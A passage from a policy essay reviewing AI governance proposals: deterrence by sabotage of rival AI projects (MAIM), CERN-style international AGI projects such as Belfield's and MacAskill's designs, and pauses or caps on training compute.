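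The advice on hardening is the opposite of Aschenbrenner's call for the state to secure the laboratories. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. One is to stop short of the highest level of security for AI models, so that rivals can still see what is going on and interfere if they must.

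Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. It works on states because they have data centres to lose, but a terrorist group with a stolen model has nothing comparable that a rival could sabotage. The second part, nonproliferation, is meant to keep advanced chips and model weights away from such groups, much as governments guard the materials for nuclear weapons. The third part, competitiveness, includes making chips and drones at home, because the US depends on Taiwan for its best chips and could lose that supply in a war.

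The parts of the strategy conflict in places. A security team would find it difficult to guard weights against criminals while leaving them exposed to foreign intelligence. A secure domestic chip supply would also remove one of the weak points that make sabotage possible. But a government could adopt nonproliferation and competitiveness without accepting MAIM, and some of MAIM's critics support both.

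### Does MAIM already exist?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can already sabotage each other's AI projects, and predict that they will do so if a rival bids for dominance. They recommend that governments preserve this vulnerability and make it safer. One could accept the prediction or the recommendation without the other. An American hawk, for example, might believe that China will sabotage US projects and conclude that the US should build stronger defences.

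Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, taking the US as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone gets superintelligence (about 70% likely, in his view).
- If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If it does, the US will back down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

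These estimates multiply to about 25%. They are Delaney's own judgement, and he notes that the second depends partly on the third, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the US to hit back hard. He counts a six-month delay as a success, and treats separately the question of whether the standoff would then last for the years that safe development might need.

One reader of the review put the chance that China slows the US through low-level sabotage at about 60%, mostly because cyberattacks are already routine, but thought China would be reluctant to launch direct strikes. Another doubted that low-level sabotage was that likely, arguing that elderly party leaders will find talk of superintelligence outlandish and that the heads of Chinese companies will always be able to tell them China is close behind.

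Evidence on Chinese policy supports the second reader for now. If most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported in 2025, China has little reason to race or to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones, and that intelligence services need no special reason to spy on a rival's technology or prepare attacks on it. They are probably right about preparations, but preparing an attack is much easier than carrying one out, and the prediction depends on a government being willing to attack.

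*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ends by asking why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage intended to stop AI progress. Their absence is awkward for MAIM's prediction of sabotage, but supporters can answer that no state has come close enough to dominance to provoke it. If that is true, the absence of sabotage so far is very weak evidence for or against the prediction.

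The recommendation depends on values as well as predictions. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China doesn't stop. For the slowdown, he multiplies the chance of solving alignment with the extra time by the value of a future that the US and China share. For the race, he multiplies the chance of solving alignment in a hurry by the value of a future that the US dominates.

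Suppose the slowdown raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. Ignoring the risk of war, someone should then prefer the slowdown if they think a shared future is worth at least five-eighths as much as an American one. A 10% risk that the standoff ends in a war that destroys everything of value raises that threshold to about seven-tenths. Two people with the same forecast of AI progress can easily disagree about whether a shared future is worth that much.

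### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Much of the early criticism attacked the analogy with MAD. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney of IAPS, lists seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable and concludes that AI projects clearly fail four of them and may fail the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to most of the seven, though they reject the comparison with MAD as a test of whether deterrence by sabotage would work.

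| Condition for nuclear deterrence | Doubts of Wildeford and Delaney about AI | Position of Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | AI improves gradually, so no single step calls for a response | Fully automated AI research is a red line, and vague lines can also deter |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Developers could hide projects or spread them over many sites | Governments can add inspections and chip tracking to spying |
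| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the source of an attack | Sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it |
| The victim can still hit back | Nobody knows what an AI-enabled attack would leave intact | MAIM depends on stopping a project early and doesn't need retaliation |
| Hitting back almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail, and the target may rebuild | Today's data centres are large, costly and exposed |
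| Owners seldom lose control of the weapons | Developers could lose control of the AI | This gives rivals, and even allies, another reason to worry |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments don't yet think in these terms | Norms adapt, and MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument on retaliation. Under MAD a state responds to an attack, whereas under MAIM it tries to stop a project before it becomes dangerous. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

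One weakness of that comparison is that Iran, unlike the US and China, has no nuclear weapons to answer an attack with. A campaign against Iran shows that a great power will sabotage a weaker state, but it is little evidence of what China would dare to do to the US.

Their claim that sabotage deters even when nobody can trace it also conflicts with their proposal to use small early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The warning works only if the rival realises it was attacked and can identify the attacker. If a training run quietly goes wrong, its developers may blame a bug.

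### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks's main candidate for a red line is what he and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. The MIRI essay, part of a series whose writers speak only for themselves, argues that this line comes very late, since a state that waits for full automation is reacting to the last step before superintelligence. It also argues that developers would approach the line gradually, by letting AI do a little more of the work each month. Deterrence theorists call this salami slicing, because each step seems too small to be worth a fight.

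Capabilities also tend to improve together. A developer that trains a better programming model for commercial reasons also gets a model that is better at AI research. The model can improve further after its initial training, as GPT-4 did in METR's tests. Even the developer can't predict exactly what a new model will do, and a foreign government has to guess with less information.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to David Abecassis, who argued that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before a rival could act. They answer that most projections put it at months to years. If those projections prove wrong, they say, the inspections that MAIM encourages would let states agree on earlier red lines.

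They also reply, more boldly, that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that the US could respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew nothing would happen.

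These examples show that a vague threat can work, at least against acts that everyone recognises as hostile. A jet in foreign airspace is plainly trespassing, but the US government could honestly believe that a larger data centre in Texas was nowhere near the threshold for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague to shape anyone's expectations, and they rely on continuing talks between governments to clarify the rest.

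The speed of progress makes this harder. Delaney observes that if AI improves very fast, China may notice too late, and if it improves slowly, the US may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. MAIM works best in between, when the critical phase lasts months or a few years. Inspections would widen that range, but the MIRI essay argues that the plan for obtaining them is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to win access for inspectors, yet a state already needs some access to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines whether spying alone could provide that access.

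The MIRI essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors could see both, and an attack at that stage would leave more room for error. But this form of deterrence would stop all advanced AI development, including the useful kinds that MAIM would permit, and would turn MAIM into a way of enforcing a compute cap.

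### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Sabotage also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, under which a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might draw a nuclear response. China's leaders could prefer the risk of American domination some years from now to the risk of nuclear war this month. Physical attacks would be riskier. Delaney notes that the US apparently couldn't tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so it might assume the warhead was nuclear.

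A government that sees this could threaten massive retaliation, move its AI projects into protected sites and hide their progress. Wildeford and Delaney describe this strategy as risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules, and it would preserve the chance of an American victory. Aschenbrenner wants something close to it. If both governments adopted it, neither would be vulnerable or well informed, and MAIM requires both conditions.

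In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree about the danger but say the race to superintelligence creates it, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even start a preventive war if it lost hope of stopping or stealing the leader's work. A public escalation ladder with small first steps should make such a war less likely.

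This reply defends the prediction better than the recommendation. If states will sabotage each other anyway, critics can't blame the people who predicted it. But Hendrycks and his co-authors also urge governments to announce the threats and leave their projects exposed to attack, and both choices affect the risk. Delaney's second figure implies perhaps a 40% chance that China would hold back. If that is right, advice that made Beijing more confident about attacking would add to the danger in the cases where it would otherwise have done nothing.

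The RAND commentators also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description fits the bid for total dominance, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. For now, most governments regard training an AI model as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war, so the state that strikes first will look like the aggressor. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that view to change as security officials grasp the stakes.

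### How long sabotage would delay a project

The RAND commentators' most damaging objection is that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or carries on and is attacked. The threat therefore seems to give it no added incentive to halt.

A small calculation shows how strong the objection is. Suppose a government values superintelligence at V, expects to spend a further C on getting it, and thinks sabotage will stop the project with probability p. Continuing has an expected value of (1 − p)V − C and giving up has a value of zero, so the government does better by continuing as long as p is below 1 − C/V. If superintelligence is worth 100 times the remaining cost, giving up makes sense only if the government thinks sabotage is more than 99% likely to succeed.

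No one can promise that sabotage would be 99% effective, because developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version when something breaks. The MIRI essay estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games its writer had watched, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, and AI development slowed but never stopped, though he admits that the sample is small.

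If a government thinks a world in which both sides hold back is worth half as much as winning, then with the same costs, sabotage needs to work only about 49% of the time to deter it. A believable promise that the rival will stop too does more for deterrence than any plausible improvement in cyberattacks. Delaney thinks China could make such a promise, since a government worried enough to attack American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects.

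Hendrycks and Khoja make a related argument that deterrence leads naturally to agreements, because wary rivals won't accept a halt without some way to detect and punish cheating. They also think sabotage is useful against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival has to spend money on protection instead of research, has an incentive to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Slowing a rival and learning its intentions are real benefits, but they wouldn't be enough to prevent superintelligence.

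Whether a delay is enough depends on which danger a state fears. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the US when they wrote, so a six-month setback to the leading American project would have closed the gap. That might be enough if China fears only American domination, but if it also fears that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, a delay that lets both sides build one at the same time doesn't remove that danger.

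Better algorithms could eventually make training runs small enough to hide from saboteurs. One reader of Delaney's review calculated that if training efficiency improves about threefold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. Aschenbrenner's rate for algorithms is almost the same. A state could hide a $4 million run almost anywhere, although it would still need many chips to run thousands of copies of the finished model as researchers. MAIM therefore depends on the trend toward bigger data centres, and the algorithmic gains in Aschenbrenner's forecast weaken the case for MAIM. One supporter of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that states might agree to keep their compute concentrated so that each could still threaten the other's.

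### Making a rival's lead survivable

RAND researchers have since looked for ways to keep the peace that don't rely on sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that a threat to attack would be credible and sees no obvious threshold for carrying it out. He proposes mutual restraint, assurances between the two governments, and resilience, meaning the ability to withstand whatever the other side's AI can do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) emphasize resilience most. They advise the US to prepare its defences against AI-enabled weapons and keep its options open, whoever gets ahead, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

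The resilience approach challenges MAIM's first premise, that a state without superintelligence will be helpless. A government that trusted its submarines and isolated command systems to survive would have less reason to strike data centres. Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their arsenals to keep a credible deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that superintelligence could undermine deterrence altogether. If they are right, a government that had invested in resilience would still have to decide whether to attack.

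## The case for an international project on the model of CERN

If rival governments built AGI together, none of them would have to decide whether to sabotage the others' project. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments founded in 1954 to pool expertise and resources on a scale that Chatham House describes as beyond the means of any single country. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" expect frontier training to become that expensive too. They also argue that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a company or a single state, a claim that doesn't follow from the cost.

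### From rising costs to a shared budget

Physicists began to share accelerators because progress required ever larger ones, which outgrew the budgets of individual scientists, then universities, then small countries. Belfield expects computing clusters to outgrow budgets in the same way. He uses an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run, on a cluster worth between $100 million and $1 billion. The run costs less than the cluster because it uses up only part of the chips' working life. In his table of past and future models, each generation costs roughly ten times as much as the one before. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around 2030 would then cost $10 billion to $100 billion and need a cluster worth up to $1 trillion.

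Universities, start-ups and open-source groups can't pay such sums. Belfield concludes that the only remaining developers would be the biggest technology companies, a national government, or a group of allied governments working with companies.

Forecasts of what the largest training run will cost in 2030 differ by a factor of up to 100. At Epoch AI's growth rate for training costs, 3.5x a year, GPT-4's $41 million would become about $260 billion by then. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill expects a cost of $1 trillion. The difference matters because several companies could pay $10 billion without help. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, according to *Building CERN for AI* (2025), a blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Belfield himself thinks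 even hundreds of billions might be within reach of the largest companies, though they would be betting everything on it.

Rising costs therefore reduce the number of possible developers, but that doesn't mean governments have to pay. The argument for a joint project has to rest on a comparison with the alternatives, and Belfield ranks allied, national and private projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding harmful rivalry. He puts a national project first on security but last on rivalry, peace and misuse, because foreign governments would fear it and a single leader could turn it against democracy at home. He puts private projects last on legitimacy, security and safety, because investors and competitors push companies to release products quickly.

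Belfield ranks the allied project last on feasibility and private companies first, because they already exist. These rankings are his judgements, and he says the field has no consensus. Feasibility also differs from the other six qualities, because an allied project can't deliver its advantages unless governments can set it up.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield finds CERN a poor model in one respect, its inclusion of adversaries. CERN and the International Space Station could include them because their science had little military value. Frontier AI has great military value, so he considers a joint project between the US and China neither feasible nor desirable. He prefers the example of the F-35 fighter, which the US developed with Britain, Canada, Australia and other allies. Each ally's contribution determined how much technology it received and how soon. Development cost about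 $400 billion, which he compares to the cost of building and running a cluster for a 10²⁹ FLOP run. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

His partnership would include the US, its European and East Asian allies, Canada and Australia, along with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. It would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on money, sites and private partners. They commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, because other customers will already have ordered the current one.
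2. The project builds a cluster and trains a frontier model on it as a pilot, with strict security and with tests before, during and after the run. Members get access to the model.
3. If the pilot succeeds, members pay for the next generation of chips and a larger run. On current trends they would face that decision every one or two years, so nobody has to commit the full sum at the start.
4. The remaining private and national projects join. Belfield wouldn't ban outside training runs, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else.
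5. The partnership negotiates with adversaries and becomes the main place where they can monitor frontier AI.

Chips are both the reward for joining the partnership and the means of consolidation. Belfield also proposes a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, that would stop states outside his inspection regime from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips. States might have to sign it to join the partnership.

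The US has reasons to share the project with its allies. The Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the best chips. Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plentiful energy. If Washington refused to include these countries, they could withhold their resources or pool them in a project of their own. Belfield doubts that they would do much of this, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the US for defence, but he thinks the possibility gives them some leverage.

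He also expects the partnership to frighten China less than a purely American project would. A president could order a surprise attack with a secret AI system, but would find it much harder to persuade several allies and companies to take part. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run starts and how much compute it uses, and they could pass some of that information to Beijing.

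This benefit depends on allies having real influence, and Belfield doesn't expect them to have much. He thinks the US government would probably make the decisions itself to avoid deadlock, after consulting its partners, who could complain or leave. Aschenbrenner takes the Quebec Agreement as his model for an alliance, but Belfield points out that Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists to the bomb project, had no say in decisions, and couldn't get the bomb from the US after the war.

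### Who belongs, and whether everyone else has to stop

MacAskill's design gives the allies more protection. He calls it Intelsat for AGI, after the consortium that the US and its partners formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. The US would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the AI's basic goals or releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the nine founding members. The US could therefore block any major decision but would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

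Members would place half of the data centres outside the US, and leaders of every founding state would have access to a switch that shuts the centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, if engineers can make that work. These measures are meant to stop the US government from seizing the project once it has built AGI, but they could be hard to enforce because the US would physically control half the machines.

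MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely. He invites China to join later because he assumes the US wouldn't accept it as a founder. Members would need permission to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Non-members that stopped frontier training would receive cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused to stop would lose all AI-related trade.

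Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, puts more emphasis on the order of work. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a coalition of companies and countries that would first secure chips and data centres against the most capable spies, then agree on a safety plan, and only then pool resources to build much more capable AI. It could start small, as one company might commit 1% of its computing power, a rival might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Participants could also make promises that bind them only when enough others sign.

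Brundage wants the US to lead from the beginning and hopes that every country will eventually join. He thinks the coalition can't put off the question of China for long, and that China might join if the first phase is open enough to build trust. Smaller AI projects would continue as before. He leaves open whether frontier projects outside the coalition would be illegal. Until countries agree on a rule, he expects members to monitor such projects through ordinary intelligence work.

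The oldest of these plans is also the strictest. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. The US and China could sponsor it together, and any state could join. They suggested limiting everyone else to 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-4. *Taking control* (2023) presents the same institution alongside a global compute cap.

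MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe systems that match existing models. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and his co-authors set aside the question of how to persuade governments to accept the ban on outside projects, although the rest of the plan depends on it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has endorsed the general idea without proposing a design. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if all the other major companies were willing. He said he thought so, and described an international equivalent of CERN in which the best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) also quotes his caveat that a pause would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. The journalist Robert Wright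 remarked that this was easy to say, since nobody expects the other companies to agree soon.

| Proposal | Members | Is China in? | Do outside frontier projects have to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The US, allied democracies and Western companies | No, but monitoring agreements could follow | No ban, but they would struggle to get the newest chips |
| Intelsat for AGI (MacAskill) | The US, eight founding allies, and others that buy in | Not as a founder, but it may join | Yes for members, and others lose AI trade if they continue |
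| Civilian coalition (Brundage) | The US, close allies and chip-producing countries first, then ideally everyone | Not at first, but fairly early | Undecided |
| MAGIC | Any state that signs | Yes, perhaps as a co-sponsor | Yes, above a compute limit |
| CERN for the final steps (Hassabis) | Ideally the whole world | Yes, by implication | He would support a general pause |
| European CERN for AI | EU and associated states, with trusted partners such as Britain and Canada | No | No |

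Each plan uses the trend line differently. Belfield wants to pool money because costs are rising. MacAskill sees rising costs as a reason to hurry, because governments might manage a $1 trillion run but hardly a $10 trillion one. He would have the project pay for runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts AGI arriving sooner in exchange for a lead big enough to let the developers stop when they need to. Hausenloy and his co-authors rely on compute mainly to enforce the ban.

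Brundage's argument hardly depends on the cost trend. His reasons are that the best safety and security engineers work for competing companies, and that everyone on Earth bears the risk and so deserves a share of the benefits and some say in decisions.

These differences determine how much a break in the trend would damage each proposal. Belfield's plan, as he concedes, depends on scaling, and it would also lose much of its appeal if nobody could concentrate enough electricity. Cheap training runs would remove the need to share costs and make it easier for outsiders to compete. OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 was a small example of how the trend could break. Hausenloy and his co-authors would respond by lowering the compute limit as algorithms improve, which would bring more and more ordinary computing under control. Brundage's reasons for cooperation would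 still hold, but his coalition would lose part of the advantage that is supposed to keep it ahead of outsiders.

### The European plan to catch up

In Brussels, "CERN for AI" usually means a European project that would compete with existing AI developers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for one, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a possible design. Its plan would not require any other developer to slow down.

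The think tank starts from the same growth in AI as the other writers. In its first report on the subject, *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues call AI an exponential technology, see no end to its progress and conclude that Europe needs a seat at the table. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki warn that this might be the EU's last chance to catch up. They calculate that Europe would probably have to buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, and install them on no more than five campuses, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. They think it could win a share of the AI market worth trillions of euros in return.

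The 2025 blueprint puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. The institution would study how to make AI reliable, scale up promising methods, and develop applications and hardware. Elected governments would control it through a board of member states. The goal is for it to be able to work at the frontier eventually, though not from the start.

The main argument for the plan is competitiveness and independence from foreign suppliers, but safety is also part of it. A public institution could study how to make AI trustworthy without pressure from shareholders, and European hospitals and manufacturers might adopt AI more readily if they trusted its developer. But a well-funded European laboratory could also add another competitor to the AI race.

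The budget is also less than half of what Microsoft alone planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. The think tank responds that money matters less than it did, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which did well with comparatively few resources. That response weakens Belfield's argument, because governments have less reason to pool hundreds of billions if a modest budget is enough to compete at the frontier.

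### Objections and replies

A joint project could easily become a slow bureaucracy. If every member had a veto, decisions would stall, and a country with its own secret project could use its vote to delay the others. Brundage acknowledges this danger and suggests keeping the project's tasks narrow, leaving to private companies whatever they do better, and deciding in advance how to shut the project down if it fails. MacAskill's voting rules let the US act quickly on most matters but give the other members less control. Slowness would be harmless, or even useful, if MAGIC's ban worked, because nobody else could get ahead. But in Belfield's plan rivals keep working, so a slow project would lose the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

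More members also mean more people who might leak. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. Belfield replies that Americans spied on the project too, and that Washington already shares its most sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He would keep the clusters in the US under American guard. Researchers might have to work in cramped, windowless rooms and accept questions about their finances and private lives, which he expects would make hiring harder and research slower. Brundage considers dividing algorithmic secrets among teams so no single defector could reveal everything, though he worries that too much division would destroy outside trust. Hausenloy and his co-authors would let every state join the ban but restrict the most advanced research to a smaller group. Each of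 these measures improves security by giving some members less access, which makes the project less shared.

Critics also fear giving one institution so much power. Belfield acknowledges that his partnership might reduce the number of frontier developers from about four to one and so reduce experimentation, but argues that rising costs are concentrating the industry anyway. Brundage argues that a project can concentrate computing power without concentrating control over it, as with a regulated electricity monopoly. He would require broad agreement for the most important decisions and might give some of them to citizens chosen by lot.

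These replies are convincing when the alternative is a single government with a monopoly, but weaker when it is several regulated companies, each of which can expose or outcompete a reckless rival. MacAskill, who tentatively favors an international project, lists concentrated power among his main hesitations when comparing it with regulated companies.

States left outside the project might race or attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors object to any bid for a monopoly on superintelligence, and Beijing could see an alliance of the US, Japan and Taiwan as much like an American bid. Belfield expects adversaries to feel threatened because his plan would keep denying China the best chips. He hopes that monitoring and the project's slow, visible growth would reassure them.

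Brundage thinks excluded states would struggle to overtake a coalition that combines the world's talent, though he grants that China might one day match the coalition's computing power. MacAskill would offer excluded states profits and security guarantees, but the US would hold most of the votes, so Beijing would have much the same reason to doubt these promises as to doubt Aschenbrenner's offer. MAGIC avoids this problem by including China, but this also makes it the hardest to set up.

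Other critics argue that the world lacks enforcement and political will more than research. Before any joint laboratory is built, they want governments to agree on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to create an agency like the IAEA to check compliance. They argue that a joint laboratory without power over other developers would be one more competitor, and that merging the leading companies would be much harder than founding an agency. They cite the nuclear and ozone treaties as precedents for settling the rules first. The nuclear case doesn't fit well, because the IAEA was founded 11 years before governments agreed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

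Hausenloy and his co-authors reply that checking finished systems comes too late if an AI can gain dangerous abilities during training, so someone has to control development itself. That is a good argument against testing models only after training, but an agency with the power to stop training runs would also address the problem. Belfield proposes both an agency and a partnership. The agency would grow out of existing safety institutes and could supervise the partnership, including the transfer of models to member countries. But he leaves the agreement with China until the final phase, while the critics want it first because a red line restrains only the countries that accept it.

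## The case for pauses and caps on training compute

A red line needs something that inspectors can measure, and the compute forecast suggests that training compute could serve. If an AI system's abilities grow with the computation used to train it, governments can limit the abilities by limiting the computation. People who want pauses or caps accept most of Aschenbrenner's forecast up to AGI. They conclude that governments should stop training compute from growing, or at least hold it below the level at which superintelligence becomes possible.

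### From a growth rate to a deadline

In *Keep the Future Human*, a Future of Life Institute essay, Aguirre (2025) cites scaling laws and companies' plans to increase compute by orders of magnitude as evidence that AGI could be a few years away. He proposes regulating compute because software crosses borders easily and anyone can alter it, whereas frontier training needs huge numbers of specialised chips, nearly all of which depend on ASML and TSMC. He compares the chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and hard to produce.

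A developer can estimate how many FLOP a training run will take before starting it, but nobody can confidently predict what the resulting model will be able to do. This is a reason to cap training compute, even though a limit on dangerous abilities would be more direct. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer such a limit.

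A limit on training compute has to take effect before the largest runs pass it, and compute is growing fast. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, so at growth of 4x or 5x a year the largest run would pass a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP five or six months later. Setting the limit ten times higher would add only 17 to 20 months. Laws take longer than that. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to taking effect, and growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by 128 in that time.

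Scher and colleagues don't think anyone can predict when AI will become dangerous, and they treat this as a reason to stop early. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as what they train, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Waiting also lets chips spread to more places and gives states time to build secret data centres.

### What the main proposals would forbid

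The MIRI draft is the strictest. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit suggested for MAGIC, and would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to post-train an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments can't withdraw the many whose weights are public, but they could prevent major improvements to them.

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so the rule on clusters would make the rule on training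 harder to evade.

A council would run the agreement, with the US and China as its first members, and a technical body would do the daily work. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Against a state that kept working towards superintelligence, members could use sanctions, then cyberattacks, and as a last resort military strikes on its data centres. They would promise not to retaliate against one another for these actions. The treaty would include the same threat as MAIM, but both sides would agree in advance on what triggers it.

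The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems, experts agree that their methods work, and a single globally monitored project can proceed cautiously. The council would have to agree unanimously to relax the rules, so either the United States or China could block the change. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and the others could still attack it if it pursued superintelligence.

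In *How to not build AGI*, the eighth chapter of his essay, Aguirre proposes a training cap 1,000 times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. He also proposes a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a system, which he equates to roughly 100,000 H100s. The second limit could slow an intelligence explosion, but it applies to a connected system, so regulators would have to decide when a group of AIs doing research together counts as one system.

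The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* give an example of how the caps could come into force. The US president would ask companies to stop any run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and would press other countries to do the same. Within about a year, developers would register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chipmakers would build in a mechanism that lets large clusters keep running only with regular permission from a remote "governor". The US, China and other chipmaking countries would then found an agency like the IAEA, and each country would enforce the agreed limits at home. The cap would have no fixed term, but the agency could lower it if algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could, for example, prove their systems safe.

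Aguirre also counts compute more broadly than developers usually do. If a company trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the large model's training compute counts towards the small model's total. Without that rule, a developer could transfer much of a huge model's ability to a model officially under the cap.

The two thresholds differ 1,000-fold because they serve different aims. Aguirre uses his cap, which no model exceeded when he wrote, to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a cap would have to be quite low to stop an AGI that could badly disrupt society, so for AGI he relies on licensing and strict legal liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research. They don't know how much compute that takes, so they chose a threshold with a wide margin.

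Aguirre's cap may already be out of date. If the forum estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's largest model is right, his rules would forbid a model that is already deployed, because they cover deployment as well as training.

The campaign group ControlAI builds its plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), around the aim of stopping anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In that time, governments would build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states, and scientists would work out how to keep very capable AI under human control. Aguirre describes the plan as sending all frontier development through one international body, much like MAGIC. He also endorses it, but thinks it would need even more political will than his own plan.

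### Halts, rising caps and conditional pauses

People use "pause" for policies with very different effects. The MIRI draft would impose a halt so severe that developers couldn't even repeat the training runs of 2023. Aguirre's cap would have let them keep increasing training compute until they reached it.

A cap can also rise on a schedule, which slows development without stopping it. Suppose the largest training run would grow 5x a year without a limit, but governments only let it double each year. After four years, the largest run would be 16 times its starting size instead of 625 times. Developers and regulators would have more time to study each generation of models, but the models would keep getting more capable.

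A conditional pause lasts only while others take part. Under Aguirre's first step, the US may lift its pause if other countries refuse to follow, and at Davos Hassabis supported a pause only if the rest of the world joined. Governments risk less by agreeing to a conditional pause than by agreeing to a halt, but a single important holdout can end it. Anyone who thinks alignment will take decades will find it too fragile. Scher and colleagues say that even a five-year pause might be too short, though it might reduce the risk substantially.

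### How better algorithms erode a cap

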